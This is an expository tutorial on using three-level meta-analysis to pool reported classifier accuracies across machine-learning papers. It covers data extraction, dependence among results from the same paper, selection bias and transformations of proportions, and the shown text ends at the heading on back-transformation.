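# Pooling Reported Classifier Accuracy Across AI Papers with Three-Level Meta-Analysis

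## What is pooled, and why the results of one paper belong together

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. It might sort patches of land into forest and cropland, tweets into positive and negative, or written statements into truthful and deceptive. Researchers who build a classifier usually publish its accuracy, the share of test cases it sorted correctly. After some years a field has dozens of such papers and hundreds of accuracies, and people who want to use these classifiers need to know how well they generally work. Meta-analysis is a family of statistical methods that combine numerical results from many publications. It gives more weight to the precise results and produces an average, along with a measure of how much the results differ. Three-level meta-analysis suits classifier papers because most of them report several accuracies, and accuracies from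 the same paper tend to be similar.

Three recent papers use this method. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (Klingwort, Leach and Burger, 2026) pools 86 accuracies from 20 papers on classifying images taken from satellites, aircraft and drones, and estimates an average of 0.89. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) pools 195 accuracies from 20 papers on recognising opinion and emotion in tweets, and estimates an average of 0.80. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3,653 classification models that separate true statements from lies, and estimates an average accuracy of 74.4% for data with equal numbers of each.

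### Test sets, confusion matrices and overall accuracy

To build a classifier, researchers start with cases whose correct category they already know. They train the program on some of these cases and hold back the rest as a test set. They need separate test cases because a program can do well on its training cases by memorising them, which doesn't show how it will handle new ones.

A confusion matrix records the outcome of the test. Its rows hold the true categories, its columns the categories that the classifier assigned. Suppose a test set contains 200 tweets, 120 of them positive and 80 negative:

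| | Classifier's answer: positive | Classifier's answer: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Truly negative | 22 | 58 | 80 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and total k = 102 + 58 = 160 out of n = 200 tweets, so the overall accuracy is p = k/n = 0.80.

Other measures come from the same table. Recall is the share of a true category that the classifier finds, here 102/120 = 0.85 for positive tweets and 58/80 = 0.73 for negative ones. Precision is the share of the classifier's answers in a category that are right, here 102/124 = 0.82 for positive and 58/76 = 0.76 for negative. Overall accuracy is a single figure, so it does not show that the classifier performs worse on negative tweets. It also depends on the mix of cases. A program that labelled every tweet positive would reach 0.60 on this test set, because 60% of the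 tweets are positive. The proportion of cases in the most common category is called the majority-class share.

Klingwort and colleagues describe overall accuracy as the most popular performance metric and "arguably the least insightful". They pooled it anyway because it was the measure reported most often in the 40 classification papers they had selected. Even so, only half of those papers contained everything the analysis required. The Twitter sentiment study used accuracy for the same reason. A meta-analyst can pool only what earlier researchers published, and the pooled figure has the same weaknesses as the measure itself.

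### Effect sizes, sampling variance and weights

The number that enters a meta-analysis is called an effect size. *Fitting three-level meta-analytic models in R* (Assink and Wibbelink, 2016) follows the statistician Jacob Cohen in defining it as a quantitative indication of the degree to which a phenomenon is present. In medicine and psychology, an effect size usually compares two groups, such as patients with and without a treatment. In a synthesis of classifier accuracies, the effect size, written y, is the accuracy itself rather than a comparison, normally after a transformation that makes it better behaved near 1. Raw accuracies are enough to show the principle of pooling.

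Every result also has a sampling variance, written v, because its test set is finite. Another 200 tweets from the same source would have given a slightly different accuracy. For a raw proportion p from n independently drawn test cases, v is approximately p(1 − p)/n. In the example, v is 0.80 × 0.20 / 200 = 0.0008. Its square root, 0.028, is the standard error, and about two standard errors either side of 0.80 gives a range of 0.74 to 0.86. Analysts usually treat v as known because they can calculate it from the published figures before fitting any model.

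More precise results should get more weight. The standard rule, which Cochrane's *Introduction to meta analysis* sets out for medical reviewers, weights each result by the inverse of its variance, w = 1/v. The pooled estimate is the sum of the weighted results divided by the sum of the weights. In Cochrane's teaching example of seven trials comparing caffeinated with decaffeinated coffee, with headache as the outcome, a trial with 32 participants gets 2.9% of the weight and one with 132 participants gets 26.4%.

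The meaning of the weighted average depends on what we assume about the true values behind the results. Under a common-effect model (many textbooks write "fixed-effect"), all results estimate the same true value and differ only through sampling error. Under a random-effects model, each study has its own true value, and these values vary around an average. Zecchinato, in *Three-level meta-analysis models in R*, describes each study as an independent draw from "a universe of populations". The goal is then to estimate the mean and variance of the distribution of true values. With one result per study, this variance is the between-study variance σ²_B, and the weight of a result changes from 1/v to 1/(v + σ²_B).

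The choice can move the answer a long way. Take three invented papers with one accuracy each, and suppose that true accuracies vary between papers with a standard deviation of 0.10, so that σ²_B = 0.01:

| Paper | Test cases | Accuracy | v | Weight, common-effect | Weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.70 | 0.0021 | 4% | 30% |
| B | 200 | 0.80 | 0.0008 | 11% | 34% |
| C | 900 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 85% | 36% |

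The common-effect average is 0.88 with a standard error of 0.009, and paper C almost determines it alone because its test set is large. The random-effects average is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.060, because a large test set gives a precise estimate of the accuracy of paper C's classifier but little information about classifiers in other papers.

The common-effect model is hard to defend for machine-learning papers because nobody expects a neural network that maps slums and a decision tree that maps crops to share a single true accuracy. The satellite-image and Twitter sentiment studies both use random-effects models, which assume that the true values follow a normal distribution. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, warn reviewers to interpret the results of such models carefully.

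### Why accuracies from one paper are not independent

The two models also assume that the results are independent, meaning that the deviation of one result from its expected value should give no information about the deviation of any other (Van den Noortgate, López-López and colleagues, 2013, *Three-level meta-analysis of dependent effect sizes*).

Classifier papers routinely violate this assumption. A typical team collects one dataset, cleans and labels it in one way, splits it once into training and test cases, and then tries several algorithms. Every algorithm will score higher if the tweets are easy to classify and lower if the labels are full of errors. So if the first accuracy in a paper is unusually high, the next one will probably be high as well.

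Results from one paper are linked in a second way when the algorithms share test cases. If five algorithms classify the same 200 tweets, all five may misclassify a sarcastic tweet, and a test set that by chance contains many such tweets will lower all five accuracies. Shared test cases make the sampling errors correlated, whereas a shared dataset or cleaning procedure makes the true accuracies similar. Using separate test sets within a paper would remove only the correlation between sampling errors. Some methodologists used to argue that results from separate samples count as independent even if they come from the same study. Van den Noortgate and colleagues reject this view because the authors, procedures and setting remain the same.

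If m results have equal variance and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m times the variance of a single result. Averaging ten independent results therefore cuts the variance to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.6, the factor is (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10 = 0.64, so the ten results carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Treating them as independent would make the standard error of their average too small by a factor of about 2.5.

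Papers that report many results can also dominate an average that gives every result the same weight. In the satellite-image study, 14 of the 20 papers contributed more than one result, and one, by Nazir and colleagues, contributed 27. That paper would have 31% of the weight in such an average, compared with 5% if every paper were weighted equally. It also has the highest estimated accuracy of the twenty, 0.99. In the Twitter sentiment study, every paper contributed at least two results, and the largest contribution was 39 of the 195 results (20%).

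Results from different papers can also be dependent, because research groups publish more than once and different groups use the same public data. Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 56% reanalysed existing datasets, and 74 used the same family of datasets of genuine and fake online reviews. They therefore grouped their results by dataset instead of by paper.

### Ignoring, selecting, averaging or modelling

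When a paper reports several accuracies, an analyst can ignore the dependence among them, keep only one, average them, or model the dependence.

Ignoring this dependence makes confidence intervals too narrow, produces too many false findings of significance, and gives too much influence to papers with many results. Van den Noortgate and colleagues consider this tolerable when only one or two studies in a large collection have overlapping results, and even then they recommend comparing the results with those of other analyses. Collections of classifier papers rarely meet that condition.

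Keeping one result per paper removes the dependence within papers, but requires a rule for choosing which result to keep. Abd-Alrazaq, AlSaad and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of performance of wearable artificial intelligence*, studied classifiers that detect depression from wristbands and similar devices. They pooled the highest and the lowest reported accuracies separately, and got 0.89 and 0.70. Keeping each paper's best result would therefore give a much higher estimate than keeping its worst. Choosing a result at random avoids this bias but discards data, and would have reduced the Twitter sentiment study from 195 results to 20.

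Averaging the results within each paper makes sense if they all measure the same thing, but it artificially reduces their spread and erases differences that readers may care about. A comparison between a neural network and a decision tree is most informative when both ran on the same tweets after the same preparation, and such comparisons exist only within papers. Assink and Wibbelink add that using a single figure per study assumes that the results within a study do not truly differ, which is usually doubtful. Bilici (2025), in *Six ways to handle dependent effect sizes*, found existing applications in a neighbouring branch of meta-analysis that treated results as independent, picked one at random or averaged them, which biased the estimates or lost information and power.

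Modelling the dependence between a paper's results lets an analyst keep all of them. The older multivariate approach requires the correlations between results from the same sample, which authors seldom publish. For two classifiers, an analyst would need to know how often both fail on the same test cases. Robust variance estimation, a method from 2010, avoids that requirement by correcting the standard errors of an ordinary random-effects model, but it typically gives only the total variation in true values. A three-level model also doesn't need the correlations, and it separates the variation within papers from the variation between them. It treats each observed accuracy as the sum of an overall average, a deviation for the paper, a deviation for the particular result, and sampling error. *The application of meta-analytic (multi-level) models with multiple random effects* (Fernández-Castilla,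 Jamshidi and colleagues, 2020) reports that robust variance estimation and multilevel models have performed similarly in simulations. The separate variances are therefore the main reason to prefer the three-level model here.

### Origins of the three-level model

Multilevel models first became popular for grouped data, such as pupils within schools. In 1985 Stephen Raudenbush and Anthony Bryk pointed out that meta-analysis has the same structure, with participants inside studies. Fernández-Castilla and colleagues explain that the ordinary random-effects model is therefore a two-level model. The three-level model adds a level between these two. For classifiers, level 1 is the test cases behind a result, level 2 is the results within a paper, and level 3 is the papers.

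Three publications made the extension known. Spyros Konstantopoulos described it in 2011 for estimates nested in a larger unit, such as a paper, laboratory or research group, according to The metafor Package's *Konstantopoulos (2011)* page. In 2013, Van den Noortgate and colleagues examined its use for studies that measure several outcomes on the same participants. The model has no explicit term for correlated sampling errors, but the estimated effects and standard errors were still unbiased in their simulations. Cheung (2014), in *Modeling dependent effect sizes with three-level meta-analyses*, recast the model as a structural equation model, which describes relations among observed and unobserved variables, and extended the usual measures of heterogeneity to three levels. Assink and Wibbelink still called the approach "rather unknown" in 2016, when they wrote their tutorial for metafor,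 a free package for the statistical software R. The satellite-image and Twitter sentiment studies later used the same package.

Novianti, Roes and Eijkemans (2014), in *Evaluation of Gene Expression Classification Studies*, collected 61 classifiers from 48 papers on diagnosing or predicting non-cancer diseases from gene activity. They treated each paper as a cluster with its own random effect in a logistic regression, but included no separate term for differences between classifiers in the same paper. Few of the papers had more than one classifier, so there was little within-paper variation to estimate. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues applied a three-level model to classifier accuracy in 2023, and reviewers in other fields have since used it.

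One of the latest applications, *Performance of artificial intelligence models for monitoring psychological stress*, covers classifiers that detect stress without physical contact. It combines 17 accuracies from 8 studies and 13,910 test instances into an average of 81.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.4% to 91.5%. The interval is wide despite the thousands of test instances because most of the variation is between studies, and there are only eight studies.

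## Extracting results from papers that report several

Before pooling anything, someone has to read the papers and copy their results into a table with one row for every accuracy. Each row needs a label for the study, a label for the result, the number of correct classifications k, the number of test cases n, and any features that may later explain why accuracies differ. Two invented papers on tweets would give rows like these:

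| Study | Result | Algorithm | Evaluation | k | n | Majority-class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Naive Bayes | Separate test set | 148 | 200 | 0.60 |
| A | 2 | Support vector machine | Separate test set | 160 | 200 | 0.60 |
| A | 3 | Neural network | Separate test set | 168 | 200 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | Random forest | Cross-validation | 1,312 | 1,600 | 0.50 |

The analyst uses the study column to group results from the same study and a dataset column to group papers that share data. Loconte and colleagues recorded both for every model they coded.

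Most papers lack some of the information required for the extraction table. The person filling it in then has to make choices, and some of these choices change the pooled accuracy.

### Choosing the papers

Klingwort and colleagues searched academic databases for papers from 2018 to 2023 that contained the terms "remote sensing", "machine learning" and "sustainable development goals". They found 998 and drew a random sample of 200, and three reviewers independently judged the titles and abstracts. Each reviewer accepted between 77 and 81 papers, but all three agreed on only 57. Each therefore accepted at least 20 papers that a colleague had rejected, and a majority vote would probably have produced a larger collection.

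Of the 57 papers, 17 predicted numbers instead of categories, which requires other performance measures. Only half of the remaining 40 were usable. These 20 are a tenth of the sample, so at the same rate the full 998 would have supplied about 100. Klingwort and colleagues cite simulations in which three-level models worked with as few as 20 to 40 studies, and they place their own analysis at the lower limit of that range.

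Rohde and colleagues restricted their search to English-language work from 2022. They started with 411 records and kept 87 after reading the abstracts. They then removed 16 for signs of predatory publishing (journals that take authors' fees but do little checking). After reading the other 71 in full, they kept 20.

Loconte and colleagues had far more records to screen, so they used ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and moves the most promising records to the top of the list. Reviewers stop after a long run of irrelevant records, so they never see most of the list. As a check, two reviewers looked again at 220 of the records they had rejected in the first search and restored 20.

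| | Satellite-image study | Twitter sentiment study | Deception-detection study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records found | 998 | 411 | 29,023 |
| Left after screening abstracts | 57 (from a sample of 200) | 87 | 579 |
| Papers pooled | 20 | 20 | 161 |
| Results pooled | 86 | 195 | 3,653 |
| Results per paper | 4.3 | 9.8 | 22.7 |

The last row depends partly on how finely the coders divided each paper. Loconte and colleagues made a separate entry for every model a team had trained. Even simple counts can contain errors. Klingwort and colleagues give 87 results in one passage, but their study-by-study list adds up to 86.

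### Recovering k and n

A confusion matrix supplies both numbers and lets the coder check the published accuracy. Klingwort and colleagues dropped two papers because the confusion matrices did not match the reported results. This check is usually impossible. In the Twitter sentiment study, 77% of the results came without per-class measures and an accompanying confusion matrix.

If a paper gives no matrix, the coder multiplies the accuracy by n and rounds to a whole number. An accuracy of 0.87 on 320 cases could mean 277, 278 or 279 correct answers. This uncertainty is harmless because rounding to two decimals changes the accuracy by at most 0.005, well below its standard error of 0.019. With 100,000 test cases, however, the standard error is only 0.001, so the rounding error can be several times larger, and v understates the uncertainty in the published figure.

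Some papers report the recall for each category but no overall accuracy. The coder can calculate it by multiplying each recall by the number of test cases in that category, adding the products, and dividing by the total number of test cases. Medical researchers call the recall for ill people sensitivity and the recall for healthy people specificity. *Machine learning of neuroimaging to diagnose cognitive impairment and dementia* (Pellegrini, Ballerini et al., 2018) reviews classifiers that read brain scans. One classifier, from 2015, separated 99 patients with Alzheimer's disease from 99 healthy people with a sensitivity of 0.789 and a specificity of 0.810. It therefore got 0.789 × 99 + 0.810 × 99, or about 158, of the 198 cases right, an accuracy of 0.80.

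No whole number of correct results out of 99 patients gives an accuracy of 0.789, since 78 gives 0.788 and 79 gives 0.798. The reported figure could be an average over several rounds of testing. A coder who finds such a mismatch should recheck how the classifier was tested, because the answer may change n.

Other measures cannot replace accuracy. The F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of one category, ignores correct answers in the other category, so F1 and n alone are not enough to calculate k. Of the 6,136 models that Loconte and colleagues coded, 1,257 had an F1 score but no accuracy.

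### Training, validation and test figures

Many researchers set aside a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, to choose among algorithms and settings. Accuracy on the validation set, like accuracy on the training set, tends to be too high, because the researchers picked the settings that did best on those cases.

Klingwort and colleagues could not always tell whether a paper's reported performance came from the training set, the validation set, the test set or all the labelled data. The difference can be large. Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled tweets and its classifier gets 99% of the 800 training tweets right but only 80% of the 200 test tweets. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is 0.95. A coder who recorded this as the test accuracy would overstate it by 15 percentage points and enter an n five times too large.

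A sensible rule is to take the test figure whenever there is one, record the evaluation procedure as a feature, and note when the procedure is unclear. Loconte and colleagues did this for all 6,136 models. Of these, 47% were evaluated by cross-validation, 26% on a held-out test set and 24% on a separate dataset. Only 29 models had been tested on their own training data, and for 176 the procedure was unclear. After adjusting for other differences, they predict a higher accuracy for cross-validated models (81.1%) than for models tested on a different dataset (76.4%). No extraction rule helps if information about the test cases has leaked into training.

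### Test-set size under cross-validation

In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into several equal parts, often ten. With ten parts, they train the classifier on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The published accuracy is the average of the ten test accuracies. The sample size, n, could be either the size of one part or the size of the whole dataset.

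For cross-validation, Loconte and colleagues set n to the size of the whole dataset, because all observations contribute to the procedure. For a held-out test set they calculated n from the reported split, and for a separate dataset they used its full size. For example, a classifier might reach an accuracy of 0.80 on a dataset of 1,600 statements, the median size for their online quasi-experiments. Holding out 20% gives n = 320 and a standard error of 0.022, while ten-fold cross-validation gives n = 1,600 and a standard error of 0.010. Counting only one fold would give n = 160 and a standard error of 0.032.

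The whole-dataset rule is reasonable, since the procedure yields one prediction for every case. It may still make v a little too small, because any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine parts and the ten accuracies are therefore not fully independent. Some teams also repeat cross-validation with new random divisions. Ten repetitions produce 16,000 predictions, but n should stay at 1,600 because there are still only 1,600 statements.

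### Pixels, images and people

In remote sensing, a test case can be a pixel, a group of pixels or a whole image. Suppose a team tests its classifier on 100 images of 256 by 256 pixels and gets 90% right. The standard error is 0.03 if each image is a case (n = 100), but about 0.0001 if each pixel is a case (n ≈ 6.6 million). The second figure is far too small because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a classifier that mistakes one corner of a wheat field for grassland will probably get the whole field wrong.

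Klingwort and colleagues recorded whether each paper classified pixels or larger objects, and used "unknown" where they couldn't tell. They report a typical sampling variance of about 10⁻⁸. On the transformed scale they used, this variance is roughly 1/(4n), which gives an n of about 25 million test cases. A test set can contain that many pixels, but hardly that many images labelled one by one, which suggests that some values of n were pixel counts.

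An inflated n has little effect on the pooled average in that study. True accuracies vary so much that sampling error accounts for only about a millionth of the total variance, so the weights would change little if n were much smaller. The effect is larger in a collection where true accuracies are similar, because papers whose n is a count of pixels would take almost all the weight.

The same problem occurs when a team tests its classifier on several scans of each patient or several statements by each speaker, because ten statements by one person carry less information than ten statements by ten people. Pellegrini and colleagues set different minimum sizes for different units, requiring at least 100 subjects for classifying disease but only 25 for marking brain lesions pixel by pixel. The cautious choice is to enter the number of independently sampled units and record the published unit in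 a separate column.

### Coding features and missing information

Features can describe a whole study or a single result. The year of publication is the same for every result in a paper, but the algorithm usually varies. Klingwort and colleagues coded 14 features, all at the study level, and say future work could code specific algorithms and settings for each result. Rohde and colleagues recorded the type of algorithm for each result, so they could compare algorithms within the same paper.

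Papers often leave out features that the coder needs to record. The satellite-image and Twitter sentiment studies kept such results and put them in a separate category, "unknown" or "Not specified". This keeps more data in the analysis, but the category mixes papers that may have nothing in common except poor reporting. Readers can also mistake the category's accuracy for a finding. In the satellite papers, the group with an unknown number of spectral bands (the ranges of wavelengths that a sensor measures) had the highest accuracies. Rohde and colleagues also saw high accuracies in some of their "Not specified" groups, which they interpreted as a sign of poor reporting habits.

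Missing information can also force the analyst to discard detail. Rohde and colleagues had to sort the majority-class share into a few broad bands because some papers did not report it, even though accuracy depends directly on that share.

The other option is to exclude incomplete results, as Loconte and colleagues did. This gives cleaner comparisons, but the remaining results may come from more careful teams and may not represent the field.

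Coders also disagree. Loconte and colleagues had three reviewers independently code the same 42 reports as training, and the reviewers agreed on 78–79% of entries. They had planned to have two people code every report, but there were too many, so they divided the rest among the three reviewers. When coding short conference papers, they often had to infer the type of deception or the basis for calling a statement true or false. Errors in these columns would mostly affect the comparisons between kinds of models, because the pooled accuracy depends on k and n, which leave less room for judgement.

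### From 6,136 coded models to 3,653 pooled ones

Loconte and colleagues report excluding three groups of models between coding and pooling: 1,491 without an accuracy figure, 123 that did not compare truthful with deceptive statements in the usual way, and 328 with missing information on the data or methods. That leaves 4,194 models, but they pooled 3,653. They do not explain in their methods or supplementary text why the other 541 were left out.

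Their table of moderators offers some clues about which models were left out. It lists 1,758 cross-validated models, 1,074 tested on held-out data and 821 tested on a different dataset. These add up to exactly 3,653, so models tested on their own training data were left out, which accounts for at most 29 of the missing models. The table also has no category for mixed ground truth, meaning a combination of different ways of establishing which statements were lies. Loconte and colleagues assigned 43 of the 289 reports to that category, so leaving out such models could account for many of the rest. Others may have lacked a usable n, since the number of statements was missing for some reports.

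The gap equals 13% of the models that should have remained. Nothing suggests that it biased the average, but readers cannot rule this out from the published description. A meta-analyst can avoid the problem by keeping every coded row in the file and adding a column that gives the reason for any exclusion.

### The cost of keeping only the best result

Suppose a team tests five classifiers on 100 cases each, and all five have a true accuracy of 0.80. The standard error of each result is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04, so the five published accuracies will differ by chance. A coder who keeps only the highest will usually record an accuracy above 0.80.

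For m equally good classifiers, the expected value of the best result is approximately

p + c × √(v(1 − ρ)),

where p is the true accuracy, v the sampling variance and ρ the correlation between the sampling errors of any two results. The constant c is the expected maximum of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two classifiers, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

If the errors are independent, the expected accuracy of the best of the five is 0.80 + 1.16 × 0.04, or about 0.85. Classifiers that share a test set usually have correlated errors, which reduces the bias. If the correlation is 0.5, half of the sampling variance is common to all five results and shifts them together. Only the other half contributes to the bias, so the expected best is 0.80 + 1.16 × 0.04 × √0.5, or about 0.83.

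The table shows the bias in percentage points for a true accuracy of 0.80:

| Classifiers tested | n = 100, independent | n = 100, correlation 0.5 | n = 1,000, independent | n = 1,000, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Adding more papers doesn't remove this bias, because it points in the same direction in every paper. The pooled estimate becomes more precise but stays biased. The bias is also larger in papers with small test sets and many attempts, which makes their classifiers appear better than they are.

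Researchers have a fair reason to study the best classifiers, since some really are better than others and users arguably care only about the best one. But the highest test result is not a sound estimate of the top-scoring classifier's accuracy, because part of its lead is luck. To estimate its accuracy, researchers would have to choose the classifier on the validation set and then test it on new cases.

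Pellegrini and colleagues applied the best-result rule in their review of papers from 2006 to 2016. If a team had run several experiments on the same task, the reviewers kept only the figures from the experiment with the highest accuracy. Of the 144 comparisons they tabulated, 45 used 150 participants or fewer, the range where the rule biases accuracy most. The accuracies for telling Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing were mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. For predicting which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, they were between 0.5 and 0.85. A bias of a few points cannot explain a difference that large, and if anything the rule made the classifiers look too good. The review's main conclusion, that the clinically useful distinctions were still unreliable, therefore holds.

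Their comparison of algorithms is more doubtful. They found little evidence that accuracy depended on the machine-learning method, but they had kept only the most accurate algorithm from each paper, which removed the comparisons between algorithms on the same patients and scans.

To avoid counting the same work twice, Pellegrini and colleagues also kept only the most recent or the largest paper when a research group had published several on one task and dataset. They rejected 63 papers under this rule. Even so, 119 of the 144 comparisons used data only from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. Because the reviewers could not tell which patients appeared in more than one study, they decided against a formal meta-analysis.

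Loconte and colleagues coded all reported models, partly to limit the effect of selective publication. This is the better default for a three-level analysis, which can handle many results per paper. But coding all reported models limits that effect only if the original teams published all their results. Klingwort and colleagues suspect that many teams report only their best model, in which case the other results are already missing when coding begins.

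An analyst who must choose one result per paper should use a rule that does not depend on the accuracies, and should write it down before extracting any numbers. The rule could be to take the result for the algorithm that the authors named in advance as their main one, or the result from the most independent test data.

### What reporting guidelines can fix

Authors could prevent most of these problems by adding a sentence or two. "We tested all five classifiers on the same 320 hotel reviews, 160 of them fake, and used none of these reviews for training or tuning" gives the source of the figures, the unit, n, the majority-class share and the number of models. A confusion matrix for each classifier would supply k. Klingwort and colleagues consider a confusion matrix from an independent test set the most important ingredient for comparing studies. But the matrix alone doesn't show whether the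 cases are pixels or images, or how many other classifiers the team tried.

Medicine has the longest tradition of reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should include. TRIPOD, the guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease, originally had 22 items with 37 sub-items, according to *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*. That paper notes that many cancer prediction models are poorly reported, which limits their use in systematic reviews. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guideline to cover clinical models that use either regression or machine learning.

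Another guideline, STARD 2015, applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* describes its checklist, which covers the definitions and timing of the test and reference standard, and the flow of patients through the study. It also recommends a flow diagram. A diagram that follows patients from recruitment to the final analysis shows a meta-analyst what n is and whether it counts people or scans. The same paper recommends PROBAST+AI for judging the risk of bias in prediction models. This tool helps a reviewer assess a finished paper but cannot supply numbers missing from it.

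STARD 2015 was not written with machine learning in mind. The protocol for an AI version, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, notes that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidance. A collection that goes back several years will contain many such papers.

There is less reporting guidance outside medicine. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for any science that uses machine learning, based on a consensus of 19 researchers from computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine. The checklist is for referees, journals and researchers planning a study, and it is the only guideline mentioned here that is broad enough for papers on satellite images or tweets. In deception detection, Loconte and colleagues find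 that formal reporting standards do not yet exist. They recommend that researchers use model cards, which are short summaries of a model's data, training and evaluation, and register their evaluation plans in advance. Registration would help with the best-result problem in particular, because readers could compare the models a team planned to test with those it published.

Because authors can ignore a checklist, Klingwort and colleagues want funders of projects that monitor development goals to contractually require confusion matrices and class-specific accuracies.

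## Transforming accuracies before pooling

Once the extraction table is complete, the analyst turns each result's k and n into an effect size y and a sampling variance v. The simplest y is the accuracy itself, p = k/n, which works well when accuracies are around 0.5. Many classifiers score above 0.9, where raw proportions cause problems, so analysts usually convert accuracies to another scale, pool them there, and convert the pooled value back.

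### Problems with raw accuracies near 1

An accuracy cannot exceed 1, but the normal distribution that meta-analysis relies on has no upper limit. For 198 correct answers out of 200, the standard error is 0.007, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.976 to 1.004.

The sampling distribution is also skewed when accuracy is close to 1. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.99 makes two errors on average in 200 cases. It can't make fewer than zero, which happens on about 13% of test sets, but it occasionally makes five or six.

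The most serious problem is that the variance p(1 − p)/n depends on the accuracy. It is largest at 0.5 and shrinks to zero at 1, so a result that is too high by luck also looks more precise. Suppose two teams each test a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.90 on 50 cases, and one gets 48 right and the other 42. The simple average of the two accuracies is 0.90, but the lucky result has 3.5 times the weight of the unlucky one, which raises the weighted average to 0.93.

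### Four scales for 180 correct out of 200

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The arcsine square root, or plain arcsine, is the angle whose sine is the square root of the accuracy. It is measured in radians and runs from 0 to π/2 (about 1.571). The double arcsine, which Murray Freeman and John Tukey published in 1950, averages two such angles, one for a proportion slightly below the observed accuracy and one for a proportion slightly above it.

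| Scale | Effect size y | Sampling variance v | y for 180/200 | v for 180/200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | p | p(1 − p)/n | 0.9000 | 0.000450 |
| Logit | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/k + 1/(n − k) | 2.1972 | 0.055556 |
| Plain arcsine | arcsin √p | 1/(4n) | 1.2490 | 0.001250 |
| Double arcsine | ½[arcsin √(k/(n + 1)) + arcsin √((k + 1)/(n + 1))] | 1/(4n + 2) | 1.2458 | 0.001247 |

The odds are 180 to 20, so the logit is ln 9 = 2.1972. The plain arcsine transform gives arcsin √0.9 = arcsin 0.9487 = 1.2490. The double arcsine transform averages the arcsines of √(180/201) and √(181/201), which are 1.2417 and 1.2499, to give 1.2458.

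The variances in the last column have different units, so they cannot be compared. The 95% intervals can be compared after converting them back to accuracies, which gives 0.858 to 0.942 for the raw proportion, 0.850 to 0.935 for the logit and 0.855 to 0.938 for the plain arcsine. The choice of transformation therefore makes little difference for a single result of this size.

The variance formulas come from the delta method, an approximation that multiplies the variance of p, p(1 − p)/n, by the squared slope of the transformation. The slope of the logit is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the variance of the logit is 1/(np(1 − p)), which equals 1/k + 1/(n − k). The slope of the plain arcsine is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), so p cancels and the variance is 1/(4n). Statisticians call such a transformation variance-stabilising.

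Some authors and programs leave out the ½ in the double arcsine. Lin and Xu (2020) point out in *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions* that this was the original version, and that its variance is 1/(n + 0.5). Either version works, but an analyst who combines the effect size of one with the variance of the other will have a variance that is wrong by a factor of four.

### How the scale changes the weights

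Suppose a second classifier gets 198 of 200 cases right. The next table compares its weight with the first classifier's and gives the pooled accuracy under a common-effect model, where weights depend only on v.

| Scale | v for 180/200 | v for 198/200 | Weight of 198/200 relative to 180/200 | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | 0.00045 | 0.00005 | 9.1 | 0.981 |
| Logit | 0.056 | 0.505 | 0.11 | 0.919 |
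| Plain arcsine | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 1 | 0.956 |
| Double arcsine | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 1 | 0.955 |

The logit reverses the imbalance of the raw scale. The logit variance for 198 correct answers is nine times that for 180, because there are only two errors from which to estimate the odds. The two arcsine scales give both results the same weight because their test sets are the same size.

These differences shrink in a random-effects model, which adds the heterogeneity variance to every v. If the true logits have a variance of 1, the total variances of the two results are 1.06 and 1.51. The weight of the 180 result is then only 1.4 times that of the 198 result, and the accuracy pooled on the logit scale rises from 0.919 to 0.960.

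Another weakness of the logit in small test sets is that its variance depends on the observed number of errors, so chance affects both the effect size and its weight. For the two teams with 50 test cases each, the logit gives the unlucky result 3.5 times the weight of the lucky one, and the pooled accuracy is 0.88 instead of 0.90. Lin and Xu note that this correlation between effect size and variance can cause substantial bias when samples are small. The dependence on observed errors also conflicts with the assumption that v is a fixed, known number. Arcsine variances satisfy this assumption because they depend only on n.

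### Perfect scores

Some papers report an accuracy of 100%. On the raw scale, the variance is then zero, so the common-effect weight is infinite. On the logit scale, both the effect size and its variance are infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to both the number of correct answers and the number of errors.

With this correction, 200 correct out of 200 becomes odds of 200.5 to 0.5, or a logit of 5.99, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.998. For 20 out of 20, the logit is 3.71, which corresponds to 0.976. The variance is about 2 in both cases because almost all of it comes from the term 1/0.5. The larger test set therefore gets barely more weight than the smaller one, although a perfect score on 200 cases is much stronger evidence.

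The arcsine scales need no correction for perfect scores. A perfect score has a plain arcsine of π/2 whatever the test-set size n, with the usual variance of 1/(4n). Its double arcsine increases with n, from 1.461 for 20 test cases to 1.535 for 200.

### Converting the pooled value back

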